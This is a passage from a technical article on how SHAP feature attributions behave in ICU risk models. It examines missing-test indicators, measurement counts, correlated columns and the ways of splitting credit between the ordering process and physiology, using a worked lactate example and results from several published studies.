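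Chen and colleagues argued that the choice between interventional SHAP, which is "true to the model", and conditional SHAP, which is "true to the data", depends on the question. They tested each version on a case where they expected it to do better than the other.

The first case was a model that predicted defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change, and only features that the model uses can change its decision. Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking.

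The other case was a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. It used real gene measurements from patients with leukaemia and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model fitted to these data was of a type that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes the model had dropped.

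Chen and colleagues also fitted a model of death within five years to survey data on 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index zero credit, while conditional SHAP gave it some because it is correlated with the features the model used. Chen and colleagues consider conditional SHAP useful for checking whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its builders left out.

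Interventional SHAP is better suited to checking whether an ICU model uses test orders, because that is a question about the model. However, it can evaluate the model on impossible patients, such as one with a result for a test that was never ordered. Interventional and conditional SHAP agree when features are independent, but an order and its result never are, since a result requires an order. A published ranking that includes both an order and its result is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which version they used.

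### When one column holds both

Many models have a single lactate column in which a blank, or a code such as −1, marks patients with no test. In the example, this column has three levels: not measured, normal and high. It is now the model's only feature, so its SHAP value is the whole difference between the prediction and the base value, and both versions give the same value.

| Level | Patients | SHAP value | Contribution to mean absolute SHAP |
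|---|---|---|---|
| Not measured | 600 | −0.065 | 0.0390 |
| Normal | 300 | +0.035 | 0.0105 |
| High | 100 | +0.285 | 0.0285 |

The column's mean absolute SHAP value is 0.078, and exactly half of it comes from patients who never had the test. A bar chart would show one long bar labelled "lactate", which most readers would take as evidence that the model relies on lactate levels.

The value for a normal result is also misleading. With separate columns for the order and the result, a normal result lowered the predicted risk. In the merged column, a normal result raises the predicted risk by 0.035 because the value includes the effect of the order. Someone reading the explanation for one patient would conclude that a normal lactate is a bad sign.

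A beeswarm plot can reveal the problem if it marks missing values. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) shows them as grey dots. In the lactate example, 600 grey dots would appear to the left of zero.

The original model's two bars sum to 0.093, but the merged bar is 0.078. The sum is larger because the order and a normal result push the prediction in opposite directions, and each bar averages absolute SHAP values. To get 0.078, researchers have to add each patient's two SHAP values before taking the absolute value.

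### What to store when there is no result

The original table stored a 0 in the "high" column for patients with no test, as if their results were normal. Researchers more often fill such gaps with the average of the known results. Of the 400 tested patients, 100 had a high result, so the average is 0.25. To keep every prediction the same, the formula has to change:

$$\text{risk}=-0.0125+0.1625\times\text{ordered}+0.25\times\text{result}$$

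The coefficient for the order has risen from 0.10 to 0.1625. It used to compare patients who had a normal result with patients who had no test, 15% against 5%. It now compares the average tested patient with patients who had no test, 21.25% against 5%. This changes the ranking:

| Stored for patients with no test | SHAP version | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as normal) | Interventional | 0.048 | 0.045 |
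| 0 (same as normal) | Conditional | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 0.25 (average) | Interventional | 0.078 | 0.038 |
| 0.25 (average) | Conditional | 0.039 | 0.047 |

All four rows describe the same 1,000 patients with the same predictions, but the order gets from about 0.8 to 2.1 times as much credit as the result. In the last row, the order gets less credit than the result because a stored value of 0.25 occurs only in patients with no test. The result column therefore shows whether doctors ordered the test, and conditional SHAP gives that column part of the credit for the order.

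If the table has no "ordered" column, the best straight-line formula is 0.0525 + 0.25 × result. It predicts 11.5% for patients with no test, exactly the base value, so their SHAP values are zero, like those of the invented patient's bilirubin averages. Vo and colleagues proved this for any linear model with one feature. All of the credit in such a ranking comes from patients with real results, but leaving out the column makes the model less accurate. It predicts a 5.25% risk for patients with a normal result, less than half its prediction for patients with no test, although patients with a normal result die three times as often.

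Decision trees do not have this limit. A tree can split on whether the stored value lies between 0.2 and 0.3, a range that contains every patient with no test. Some tested patients would also fall in that range because real lactate values are continuous, but the hundreds of identical filled-in values still make the split useful. Filling gaps with the average therefore does not stop a tree model from using whether the test was ordered, and the credit for that information goes to the column named after the test.

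#### Experiments with missing values

Vo and colleagues randomly deleted 20% to 80% of the values in several datasets, filled the gaps in six ways and compared the SHAP values with those of a linear regression on the complete data. They also fitted XGBoost, a boosted-tree program that accepts missing values and learns at each split which branch to send them down.

Researchers deleted values at random from data on California house prices, so a blank carried no information. As more values went missing, the mean absolute SHAP value for median income fell from about 0.15 to 0.13 with the six methods that filled in the blanks, but rose from 0.33 to 0.69 with XGBoost, which was trained with the blanks left in. Blank cells often had some of the largest SHAP values, up to about 1.6 for median income. Part of the gap between XGBoost and the filling methods may come from comparing boosted trees with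 a linear regression.

With 40% or more of the values missing in the California data, XGBoost had the lowest prediction error of all the methods, but its SHAP values were about five times as far from the reference as those of the best filling method. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) studied a different pattern, in which some sites never record certain columns. Filling in those columns before calculating Shapley values produced errors up to 3.1 times those of methods that leave the gaps unfilled.

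Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, measured how much credit goes to tests a patient never had. The model predicted whether 307 people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Everyone had complete data. Kamalov hid every combination of four costly data sources (brain MRI, amyloid PET scans, spinal fluid tests and a genetic test) and recalculated the Shapley values.

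Kamalov calls the credit given to hidden tests "phantom attribution". Across five ways of handling missing values, it made up 12% to 23% of the total credit, and was lowest when the model had a missingness indicator. The range rose to 28–45% when all four sources were hidden. The methods predicted about equally well, with AUROCs between 0.881 and 0.897, so predictive performance did not reveal the problem.

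The credit given to hidden tests also depended on the reference input. Kamalov filled gaps with the average. When the reference was also an average input, hidden tests received exactly zero credit because their filled-in values matched the reference. When the reference was a sample of real participants, hidden tests received 17.8% of the credit in the same model.

Kamalov counts all credit for a hidden test as an error. That is reasonable here because every participant had every combination of tests hidden, so a gap carried no information about the person. In the lactate example, a missing test is informative, and the −0.065 for patients with no test reflects a real difference in risk. A SHAP plot looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to know how the gaps arose to tell them apart.

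#### Changes to the format of a column

Even a column with no missing values can gain or lose credit when researchers change its format. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept a model fixed and changed only how they represented its inputs. The model used US census survey data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature, with an absolute SHAP value of 0.99. When they replaced the exact age with the middle value of one of 12 age bands, its value fell to 0.37 and its rank to fifth. Age moved by up to 20 places in some cases. Merging racial categories could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero.

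Rankings over many people seem to be more stable. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) also grouped numerical features into bands. Most people's SHAP values changed materially, although the predicted class changed for only 0.8% to 5.8% of them. The overall ranking of features barely changed. This is some reassurance about hospital rankings that group laboratory values into bands, but not about choices that move the credit for an order into or out of the result column. Such a choice changed the overall ranking in the lactate example.

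### Columns that carry the same information

Real tables often record the same order in more than one column. Suppose the lactate table has both a missingness indicator and a count of tests, and each patient had either one test or none. The two columns then contain the same information, so the data cannot determine how to split the coefficient of 0.10 between them.

If the model puts all the weight for the order on one of the two identical order columns, interventional SHAP gives that column 0.048 and the other zero. If the model splits the weight evenly, each gets 0.024 and the result, at 0.045, moves to the top of the ranking. Under conditional SHAP, each order column gets 0.033 and the result gets 0.044, so the result also ranks first. But copying the order column raises the total conditional SHAP credit for the order from 0.059 to 0.065.

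How a model divides weight among correlated features depends partly on the method that fits it. In the gene experiment, Chen and colleagues first used Lasso, which tends to pick one feature from a correlated group, and then Elastic Net, which tends to spread the weight over the group. The interventional ranking found more of the true genes with Elastic Net than with Lasso. The weight was spread during fitting, not explanation, and this took seconds, whereas computing the conditional values took six hours.

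When correlated columns share credit, each can rank too low, as may have happened to the five heart rate columns in the network of Ismukhamedova and colleagues. Aas and colleagues suggest grouping features by how strongly they are correlated and reporting the sum for each group, which reduced 28 features to 12 groups in the mortgage data. In hospital data, summing over all of a test's columns gives the test's total contribution, but it again combines credit for the order with credit for the result, as the merged lactate column does.

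#### Two models, two rankings

Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, tested how much a feature-importance ranking depends on the model. They used 4,000 ICU records from MIMIC-II, an earlier version of MIMIC-III, to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. They summarized each time-varying measurement by its minimum, average and maximum. They fitted boosted trees and a set of neural networks to the same 37 features and compared the two rankings.

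Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings. It is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For the two models' rankings of features by mean absolute SHAP value, tau was 0.37, so the models agreed on the order of roughly two out of three pairs of features. The SHAP values for the minimum, average and maximum of the same measurement also differed widely, although these three features are highly correlated.

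Williamson and Feng proposed another measure, which applies the Shapley rule to predictive performance. It divides the AUROC that a model can reach among the features, crediting each with the average gain from adding it to every group of other features. This requires a new model for each group, but they needed only 119 groups and about two hours. With this measure, tau rose to 0.71, which means agreement on about 85% of pairs. The Glasgow Coma Scale ranked first with both kinds of model, although the trees favoured its average and the neural networks its maximum. The confidence intervals were wide, as expected with 4,000 patients.

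SHAP can describe both models correctly even when the tau between their rankings is 0.37. Two models can use near-identical columns in different proportions and still predict about equally well, and SHAP would correctly rank their features differently. A reader goes wrong by taking one model's ranking as a fact about patients. Williamson and Feng's measure is better suited to learning about patients because it does not depend on how one fitted model used its columns.

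The ranking doesn't include lactate because Williamson and Feng removed every feature that was missing for 30% of patients or more. They also removed respiratory rate and systolic blood pressure from an arterial line for this reason. A rule like this keeps tests that nearly every patient has and drops those that doctors order selectively. The analysis also had no counts or missingness indicators, so any signal from those orders was unavailable to the models.

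#### A shock model without lactate in its top ten

In cardiogenic shock, the heart pumps too little blood for the body, and doctors use lactate to judge how severe it is. Hu, Lui and colleagues (2023), in *A dynamic risk score for early prediction of cardiogenic shock*, built a neural network, CShock, that updates a patient's risk of the condition every hour. They trained it on 1,500 cardiac ICU patients from MIMIC-III, 204 of whom developed cardiogenic or mixed shock. The full model had an AUROC of 0.820. A version with 70 features had an AUROC of 0.802 on the same data and 0.800 on 131 patients at a New York hospital.

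Hu and colleagues calculated Shapley values for the smaller version. The ten highest-ranked features were heart rate, two admission diagnoses (a type of heart attack and acute heart failure), a score for the risk of pressure sores, the Glasgow Coma Scale, blood urea nitrogen, systolic blood pressure, chloride, sodium and the pH of arterial blood. Lactate's absence is surprising because a level above 2 mmol/L was one of the criteria they used to date the onset of shock.

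They suggest that the other top features captured most of the information in lactate. This fits their finding that a model with only the ten top features had about the same AUROC as models with more, so lactate and the other 59 features added little to those ten. Blood becomes more acidic when lactate builds up, so arterial pH is a likely source of some of the overlap. But they did not test the explanation, for instance by removing pH to see whether lactate moved up the list. Lactate's absence from the top ten doesn't show that it is a poor predictor of who will go into shock.

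Hu and colleagues filled missing values with the population average and gave the network a missingness indicator for each time-varying feature. To calculate the Shapley values, they hid a feature by setting its value to zero and its indicator to a special code at the same time. Each value and its indicator therefore seem to have counted as one feature, as in the merged lactate column. Arterial pH was among the top ten features, but doctors do not take arterial blood from every patient, so its rank may reflect acidic blood, the decision to take the sample, or both.

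## How much do ICU models rely on measurement counts?

A SHAP ranking shows which inputs move a model's predictions most, but not how much worse the predictions would be without them. Ismukhamedova and colleagues published a ranking and also fitted one model to the measurement counts alone and another to everything except the counts. The counts-only model achieved about 75% of the full model's discrimination, measured as AUROC above the 0.5 that guessing achieves, but removing the counts from the full model reduced discrimination by only about 3%. Removing them had so little effect because the measured values carry much of the same information.

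### Counts and indicators in the ranking

The study covers the first ICU stays of 65,366 adults in MIMIC-IV. The researchers fitted their models to 45,756 patients, chose settings on another 9,804 and tested the models on the remaining 9,806. Of the test patients, 1,042 (10.6%) died in hospital within 30 days of entering the ICU.

Only one of the neural network's top twelve features, the number of temperature readings, records how often staff measured something, although Ismukhamedova and colleagues mention that several other highly ranked columns were counts. Age ranked first, and the other ten were four readings from the Glasgow Coma Scale, two from a scale of agitation and sedation, two oxygen saturation readings, the average respiratory rate and the lowest mean blood pressure.

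Another version of the network also used electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and radiology reports from the same six hours. Its 1,827 inputs were the original 1,587 plus 110 columns from the ECG machine, 128 numbers that represent the text of the reports, and two yes/no columns, one for whether the patient had an ECG and one for whether they had a report. About 22% of the test patients had an ECG and 19% had a report.

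The yes/no columns for the ECG and the report ranked 16th and 18th, above everything the ECG machine recorded. The highest-ranked of these recordings was the printed statement "sinus rhythm", the heart's normal rhythm, at 106th. The first numerical measurement, heart rate, was 597th. A reader of this ranking could conclude that having an ECG matters more than what it showed.

That conclusion is doubtful, partly because the yes/no column and the 110 ECG columns change together. All patients without an ECG have the same filled-in values, so the Shapley credit can go to either the yes/no column or the ECG columns. When the researchers explained predictions only for patients who had an ECG, "sinus rhythm" rose to 13th. It rose to second when they also used only reference patients who had an ECG.

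The two yes/no columns also had almost no effect on accuracy. Marking both ECGs and reports as absent for everyone changed the network's AUROC by 0.0004. The version that never used them had the same AUROC, 0.8969. In the test set, 9.2% of patients with an ECG died, compared with 11.0% of those without one, and the death rates with and without a report were nearly equal (10.9% and 10.6%). An input can rank 16th out of 1,827 and still add nothing useful, because SHAP measures how much an input changes the predictions, not whether it makes them more accurate.

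### Single columns and blocks of columns

Ismukhamedova and colleagues also added up the mean absolute SHAP values of whole blocks of columns:

| Block | Columns | Total | Average per column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside and laboratory data, age and sex | 1,587 | 0.6599 | 0.0004 |
| ECG statements and measurements | 110 | 0.0102 | 0.0001 |
| Text of radiology reports | 128 | 0.0020 | 0.00002 |
| Whether the patient had an ECG | 1 | 0.0035 | 0.0035 |
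| Whether the patient had a report | 1 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 |

Together, the 110 ECG columns receive about three times as much credit as the yes/no column, but each one ranks below it. This is because the credit is split among many columns, as it is with the five heart rate columns. Even age, the top feature, accounts for only about 3% of the total.

Block totals have the opposite bias. They sum absolute values, so errors in the estimates do not cancel out, and a block of 1,587 columns accumulates more error than a block of one. Columns that push a prediction in opposite directions also inflate the total, as the order and the normal result did in the lactate example. The article gives no total for the 317 counts, so its SHAP results do not show their combined share.

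The model in *Development and temporal validation of a calibrated machine learning model* predicts whether a hospital patient's blood culture will grow bacteria. Its missingness indicators together accounted for 12.2% of the total mean absolute SHAP value. As a group they would rank third, behind age (42.9%) and procalcitonin, a blood marker of bacterial infection (22.7%), and ahead of body mass index (6.1%).

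### Checks on the SHAP values

In the first of two tests of their estimated SHAP values, Ismukhamedova and colleagues compared each patient's summed values with the total they should reach. The sums were off by about a third on average, but their correlation with the true totals across 2,000 patients was 0.95 to 0.97. Taking 200 samples per patient instead of 50 cut the average error to 15–16%.

In the other test, they replaced the top-ranked features with their averages and reran the network. In one comparison, this changed the predicted probabilities 38.6 times as much as replacing the same number of randomly chosen features. With 100 features, the ratio was 6.45.

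This is good evidence that the network uses the features at the top of the ranking. It does not show that a network would need them, because the researchers did not refit it after replacing them, and a refitted model can use other columns instead. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) also does not refit its models after randomly deleting half, and then three-quarters, of each patient's measurements. Refitting is likely to make a large difference for counts, since a high count often comes with an abnormal result.

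### Three answers from one set of models

To measure the contribution of the counts, Ismukhamedova and colleagues used logistic regression, a linear model that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. With all 1,587 columns, 317 of which were counts, it had an AUROC of 0.8844, slightly below the neural network's 0.8969.

| Columns in the model | AUROC | AUROC above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
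| None | 0.5000 | 0 |
| Counts only | 0.7900 | 0.2900 |
| Everything except counts | 0.8735 | 0.3735 |
| Everything | 0.8844 | 0.3844 |

The counts-only model had no test results, vital signs or age, but it still beat SOFA (0.731) and came close to SAPS-II (0.793).

The table gives three answers to the question of how much the counts contribute:

- **On their own:** the counts recover 0.2900 of the 0.3844, or 75%.
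- **When removed:** the model loses 0.0109 of the 0.3844, or 3%.
- **By the Shapley rule:** the counts get 39%.

The Shapley answer treats the two blocks of columns as the two players and the AUROC above 0.5 as the total they earn together. The two-feature formula then gives the counts:

$$\phi_{\text{counts}}=\tfrac12(0.2900)+\tfrac12(0.3844-0.3735)=0.1505$$

That is 39% of 0.3844. The other columns get ½(0.3735) + ½(0.3844 − 0.2900) = 0.2340, or 61%. With only two players, each one's Shapley value is always halfway between its value alone and the value it adds to the other.

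The gap between 75% and 3% comes from the overlap between the blocks. Only 0.0109 of the total requires the counts, and 0.0944 requires the other columns. Either block could supply the remaining 0.2791, which is 73% of the total, and the Shapley rule splits it equally between them.

Each answer suits a different purpose. For a hospital that cannot supply counts to the model, the relevant figure is the 3% loss from refitting without them. For someone who wants to know how much of a patient's risk is visible from the pattern of measurement alone, it is the 75%. The 39% is a fair division of credit by Shapley's conditions, but no experiment would produce a loss or recovery of that size.

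The 95% interval for the loss from removing the counts runs from 0.0062 to 0.0157. This puts the 3% between 1.6% and 4.1% and moves the Shapley share by less than one percentage point. These figures describe the logistic regression. The neural network can combine columns in ways that logistic regression cannot, so it may rely on the counts either more or less.

The choice of accuracy measure matters more. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) reflects the share of patients flagged as high-risk who die, averaged over alarm thresholds. Random guessing scores the death rate, which was 0.106 here. The counts alone scored 0.342 and the full logistic regression 0.546, so the counts recovered 54% of the gain over guessing, compared with 75% on AUROC. SAPS-II scored 0.404, clearly ahead of the counts, although the two were nearly tied on AUROC.

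### What the counts and the other columns contain

Some counts reveal treatment, so the 75% only partly measures how closely staff watched the patient. Park and Hong (2026), in *Missingness as Signal*, note that a recorded oxygen fraction may mean the patient was receiving breathing support, and a recorded pH may mean that staff had taken arterial blood.

Death can also shorten a record. Ismukhamedova and colleagues kept the 369 patients who died within the first six hours because excluding them would have removed some of the people an early warning is meant to find. A patient who dies after two hours cannot have six hourly heart rates, so a low count may mean that the patient has already died. This was true of 55 test patients, about 5% of the deaths.

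Those 55 patients probably have little effect on the results. Without them, the neural network's AUROC fell from 0.8969 to 0.8917, which implies that it had ranked them above about 99% of the survivors. Even if the counts-only model had ranked them above all the survivors, removing them would have lowered its AUROC from 0.790 to about 0.778.

The 3% has the opposite problem, because the remaining columns still contain information about the counts. A patient's minimum and maximum lactate are the same after one test but usually differ after several. Logistic regression can use this difference by giving the maximum a positive weight and the minimum a negative one.

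Extra readings also tend to produce more extreme values. If a patient's readings were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of six would typically be about 1.27 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 24 about 1.95. Two equally ill patients can therefore have different maximums because staff measured one of them more often. Removing all information about measurement frequency would probably reduce the model's performance by more than 3%.

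### Results from other studies

The same calculation gives similar results for Shi and colleagues' random forests, which average many decision trees. The AUROC was 0.76 with counts and gaps alone, 0.85 with measured values alone and 0.86 with both. Counts and gaps alone achieve 72% of the combined model's discrimination, removing them lowers it by 3%, and their Shapley share is 38%. The difference between 0.85 and 0.86 was not statistically significant, so the 3% could be zero. Both studies used data from the same Boston hospital, so their agreement is weak evidence about other hospitals.

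In *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues (2019) used yes/no indicators of whether each of 36 laboratory tests from MIMIC-III was missing on each of the first three days in the ICU. In a logistic regression, these indicators alone predicted death within 30 days of discharge with an AUROC of 0.684. Ismukhamedova and colleagues obtained a much higher 0.790, possibly because a yes/no indicator does not record repeated tests and the 36 tests include no vital signs. The two studies also predicted different outcomes.

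Sharafoddini and colleagues then let Lasso choose among the test results and the indicators. On every day, more than 40% of the features it kept were indicators. Half of the 72 candidates were indicators, so a random choice would have included about 50%, which makes this weak evidence of their importance. On the first day, one version of the analysis kept 26 indicators among about 58 features (45%). By the third day, it kept 17 among about 25 (68%), which is stronger evidence. The researchers suggest that doctors order much the same tests for everyone on the first day and become more selective later.

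They also added the indicators to SAPS-II, which raised its average AUROC across all their scenarios from 0.639 to 0.726. The indicators alone averaged 0.602. SAPS-II did much better in the data of Ismukhamedova and colleagues, so the indicators may add less to a stronger starting model.

Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021), in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, tested whether missingness indicators are more useful for some prediction tasks than others. Using 48,336 records from two public prediction contests, they fitted a neural network that processes a patient's record hour by hour, with and without an indicator for each variable. The four tasks were predicting death in hospital, a hospital stay longer than three days, sepsis at any time, and, at each hour, whether sepsis was present or about to begin.

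Park and Hong predicted death in hospital from ten variables recorded in the first 48 hours of 6,215 ICU stays in MIMIC-IV. They turned each variable into an image of how its values changed over time, and compared networks with and without information about which values were missing.

The table below shows how much of the discrimination each model loses without its measurement-process features:

| Study | Outcome | AUROC with | AUROC without | Share of AUROC above 0.5 lost |
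|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ismukhamedova and colleagues | Death within 30 days | 0.884 | 0.874 | 3% |
| Shi and colleagues | Death within 12 hours | 0.86 | 0.85 | 3% |
| Singh and colleagues | Death in hospital | 0.842 | 0.830 | 4% |
| Singh and colleagues | Stay over three days | 0.814 | 0.737 | 25% |
| Singh and colleagues | Sepsis at any time | 0.907 | 0.889 | 4% |
| Singh and colleagues | Sepsis, hour by hour | 0.757 | 0.766 | None (4% gained) |
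| Park and Hong | Death in hospital | 0.723 | 0.672 | 23% |

For death, the loss is 3% to 4% in the three models with many inputs and 23% in the model with ten. The overlap would lead us to expect this, since a model with few measured values has less information to replace the counts. Four of the ten variables that Park and Hong used were also missing more than 70% of the time.

Some of the 23% may come from removing false data rather than from information about which tests doctors ordered. Park and Hong filled the gaps with preset values before making the images, and the network without missingness information processed those values as if staff had measured them. Blanking out the filled-in regions, which removed the false data, raised the AUROC from 0.672 to 0.710, and adding a separate image of the gaps raised it to 0.723.

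Length of stay is the clear exception among the models with many inputs. Doctors who plan to discharge a patient soon probably order fewer tests, so the pattern of testing may reflect the discharge plan as well as the illness. The benefit also varied between patients. Among the 268 patients in the test set aged 35 or under, the indicators raised the AUROC for length of stay from 0.707 to 0.862 but lowered the AUROC for death from 0.852 to 0.847.

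The indicators helped the network in one sepsis task but not in the other. When the network predicted whether sepsis occurred at any time, it used the whole record, including the hours after doctors had recognised the infection and ordered tests because of it. This is a form of label leakage, in which an input reveals the outcome because staff recorded it after, or because, they recognised the outcome. When the network predicted sepsis hour by hour from earlier data only, the indicators no longer helped. With them, it detected sepsis earlier but also raised more false alarms.

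Large gains from indicators also occur outside intensive care. In *Missingness-aware machine learning using routine laboratory data for distinguishing hepatitis from cirrhosis*, adding indicators raised the AUROC from 0.754 to 0.841 for one type of model based on decision trees and from 0.740 to 0.836 for a support vector machine, but only from 0.797 to 0.822 for boosted trees. Boosted trees may gain less because many boosted-tree programs can already learn from blank cells. The indicators that contributed included those for a hepatitis B antigen and two markers of liver cancer, tests that doctors order when they already suspect a particular disease.

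### Rankings with no counts near the top

No count or missingness indicator is prominent in the published SHAP rankings for several recent ICU models. These rankings are weak evidence that measurement patterns do not matter, because SHAP can rank only the features that researchers give the model.

Karim, Kim and Jeong (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients*, used SHAP to explain a boosted-tree model built on summaries of routine vital signs from the first 24 hours of 51,598 MIMIC-IV stays. Its AUROC of 0.803 is only slightly above the 0.790 from six hours of counts alone, but the comparison is rough because Karim and colleagues excluded everyone who died or left the ICU in the first 24 hours, and early deaths are among the easiest to predict.

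Their summaries included the standard deviation of each vital sign as well as the minimum and maximum. The usual formula for standard deviation needs at least two readings, so a model without measurement counts can still have some information about how often staff measured a patient.

Test results and scores lead some published rankings. In *Early prognostication for ICU patients with combined respiratory and circulatory failure*, the most influential features were the lowest Glasgow Coma Scale score, age and the lowest platelet count. A platelet count is a test result (the number of clotting cells in the blood), not a count of how many times something was measured.

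*Explainable machine learning models for mortality prediction in patients with sepsis* summed SHAP values by feature group. Clinical features accounted for 36% of the total, laboratory tests for 20%, blood gases for 15%, and groups such as ventilation, interventions and demographics for the other 29%. There was no group for measurement counts, and the top three features were the SOFA score and two blood-clotting tests.

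*Predicting Future Organ Dysfunction in ICU Patients Using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2026) found that bilirubin had the largest mean absolute SHAP value, at 0.403, followed by platelets at 0.306, the dose of norepinephrine (a drug that raises blood pressure) at 0.266 and creatinine at 0.256. In the data of Sharafoddini and colleagues, bilirubin and lactate were among the tests missing for more than 60% of patients. If many patients in the newer study also had no bilirubin test, part of bilirubin's SHAP value may reflect the decision to order the test, as with the merged lactate column.

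The norepinephrine dose also records a clinical decision, since a dose above zero means that doctors had already judged the patient's blood pressure too low. *Towards actionable hypotension prediction* (2025) examined a model that predicts when doctors will start drugs of this type. The lowest blood pressure was the most influential feature, but treatments such as sedatives and electrolytes also ranked highly. A model like this would keep much of its information about clinicians' decisions even if measurement counts were removed.

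## How can the two kinds of signal be separated?

Many columns besides the test counts depend on decisions about ordering tests, so removing the counts from a table does not remove the effects of those decisions. To separate the two signals, a modeller first has to work out what each column contains.

### Sorting the columns

Counts, missingness indicators and the time since the last test are purely measurement-process features. Few columns record only the patient's state. Age does, and so does a heart rate that staff take from every patient at the same hour. Most other columns in an ICU table are mixed:

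| Column | How clinicians' decisions affect it |
|---|---|
| Minimum or maximum | More readings give more chances of an extreme one |
| Mean | Staff may take more readings in the patient's worst hours |
| Standard deviation | A patient with fewer than two readings has none |
| Result with gaps filled in | Every untested patient has the same stored value |
| Drug dose | It is above zero only if a doctor chose to treat |

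Taking more readings can raise the maximum considerably. If each reading independently has a 10% chance of passing some limit, the chance that the maximum passes it is 47% for six readings (1 − 0.9⁶) and 92% for 24 (1 − 0.9²⁴). The real gap is smaller because successive readings from one patient resemble each other, but an extra reading can never lower the maximum.

Severity scores have the same problem because they use the worst readings of the day. Suistomaa, Kari and Ruokonen (2000), in *Sampling rate causes bias in APACHE II and SAPS II scores*, found that more frequent sampling raised both scores. (APACHE II, the Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation, is an older relative of SAPS-II.) The extra sampling also lowered the standardised mortality ratio, the number of deaths divided by the number the score predicts, from 0.60 to 0.50 with APACHE II and from 0.53 to 0.41 with SAPS-II.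 For a fixed number of deaths, the scores predicted 20% and 29% more deaths, so a hospital could appear to save more lives just by measuring more often.

*A comparison of admission and worst 24-hour Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation II scores* covers 11,107 admissions to one ICU between 1993 and 2003. Using the worst readings from the first 24 hours instead of the admission readings raised the mean score from 12.7 to 15.4 and the predicted death rate from 15.5% to 19.3%. Some patients did get worse after admission, but the worst of several readings can never be better than the first, so part of the increase would occur even in stable patients.

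Even an average can combine a patient's physiology with how often staff measured it. For example, a patient's heart rate might be 80 for five hours, with one reading an hour, and 120 in the sixth hour, when a worried nurse takes five readings. The mean of the ten readings is 100, but the average over the six hours is about 87.

A modeller can remove much of the signal from measurement frequency by keeping one reading per hour, which also imitates a hospital that measures less often. This works for vital signs, which nearly every ICU patient has hourly, but not for lactate, because nobody draws blood for it every hour.

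### Comparing models built on each group of columns

After sorting the columns, a modeller can fit a process-only model, a value-only model and a combined model. All three should use the same patients, the same train-test split and the same type of algorithm. Age and sex should be in all three or in none, since otherwise the comparison also measures their effect.

In the hypothetical ICU where doctors ordered lactate for 400 of 1,000 patients, the value-only model treats the 600 untested patients as if their results were normal.

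| Model | AUROC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Same risk for everyone | 0.500 | 0.357 |
| Process-only (ordered or not) | 0.692 | 0.326 |
| Value-only (high or not) | 0.640 | 0.325 |
| Combined | 0.728 | 0.313 |

The order is clearly the better predictor by AUROC, but the order and the high result are almost tied by log loss. The order splits the patients into two large groups, which helps to rank them, while the high result identifies 100 patients with a 40% risk of death, which lowers log loss. A study that reports only one of these measures can make either signal look stronger.

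The comparison also depends on how the columns are sorted. Maximums and severity scores mix physiology with the testing process. If they go in the value-only model, it keeps some of the process signal, and the loss from removing the counts looks too small. If they go in the process-only model, its performance partly reflects physiology. Fitting the models both ways gives a range that shows how much the result depends on this choice. The two groups still overlap however the columns are sorted, and a Shapley calculation that treats each group as a block splits that overlap equally between them.

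### Why deleting the order column is not enough

With both columns in the table, the coefficient for a high lactate result was 0.25. If the modeller deletes the order column and refits, the 900 patients without a high result form one group, of whom 75 (8.3%) died. The death rate among patients with a high result is still 40%, so the coefficient rises to 0.317.

The increase is part of the ordering signal. Every patient with a high result had an order, compared with a third of the others, so the result column picks up two-thirds of the order's coefficient:

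$$0.25+0.10\times\left(1-\tfrac13\right)=0.317$$

The mean absolute SHAP value of the result rises from 0.045 to 0.057. A published ranking from this model would not include the order column, but more than a fifth of the credit assigned to "lactate" would come from doctors' decisions to order the test.

Replacing missing test results with the average is no better, because it makes the linear model less accurate and a tree model can still recover whether the test was ordered.

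Sisk and colleagues describe pattern-specific models, an alternative in which the modeller fits a separate model for each combination of available tests, so no missing values need to be filled in. Everyone in the model for tested patients had an order, so the order cannot receive any credit. That model's base value is 21.25%, the average risk of tested patients. A normal result lowers the prediction from there by 6.25 percentage points, and a high result raises it by 18.75 points.

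The drawback is that ten tests that doctors may or may not order have 1,024 possible combinations, and many would have too few patients. The Shapley credit given to a test's result also applies only to the kind of patient doctors chose to test.

### Training with process columns and dropping them at use

In 2021, researchers tried keeping the process columns while fitting a model and ignoring them afterwards. Their models predicted when doctors would start vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, from one to twelve hours in advance. The data came from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and Methodist LeBonheur Healthcare in Memphis:

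| Cohort | Admissions | Share given vasopressors | AUROC at four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, intensive care | 12,999 | 11.5% | 0.889 |
| Memphis, intensive care | 2,137 | 12.4% | 0.822 |
| Memphis, general wards | 59,750 | 0.9% | 0.862 |

The researchers calculated the AUROCs for combined models on the same cohorts they used to fit those models. The models were logistic regressions with 62 physiological columns (age, 30 vital signs and laboratory results, and the square of each) and 35 yes/no columns for whether staff had measured something in the past hour, in the past eight hours or ever. The researchers filled in missing values with normal ones.

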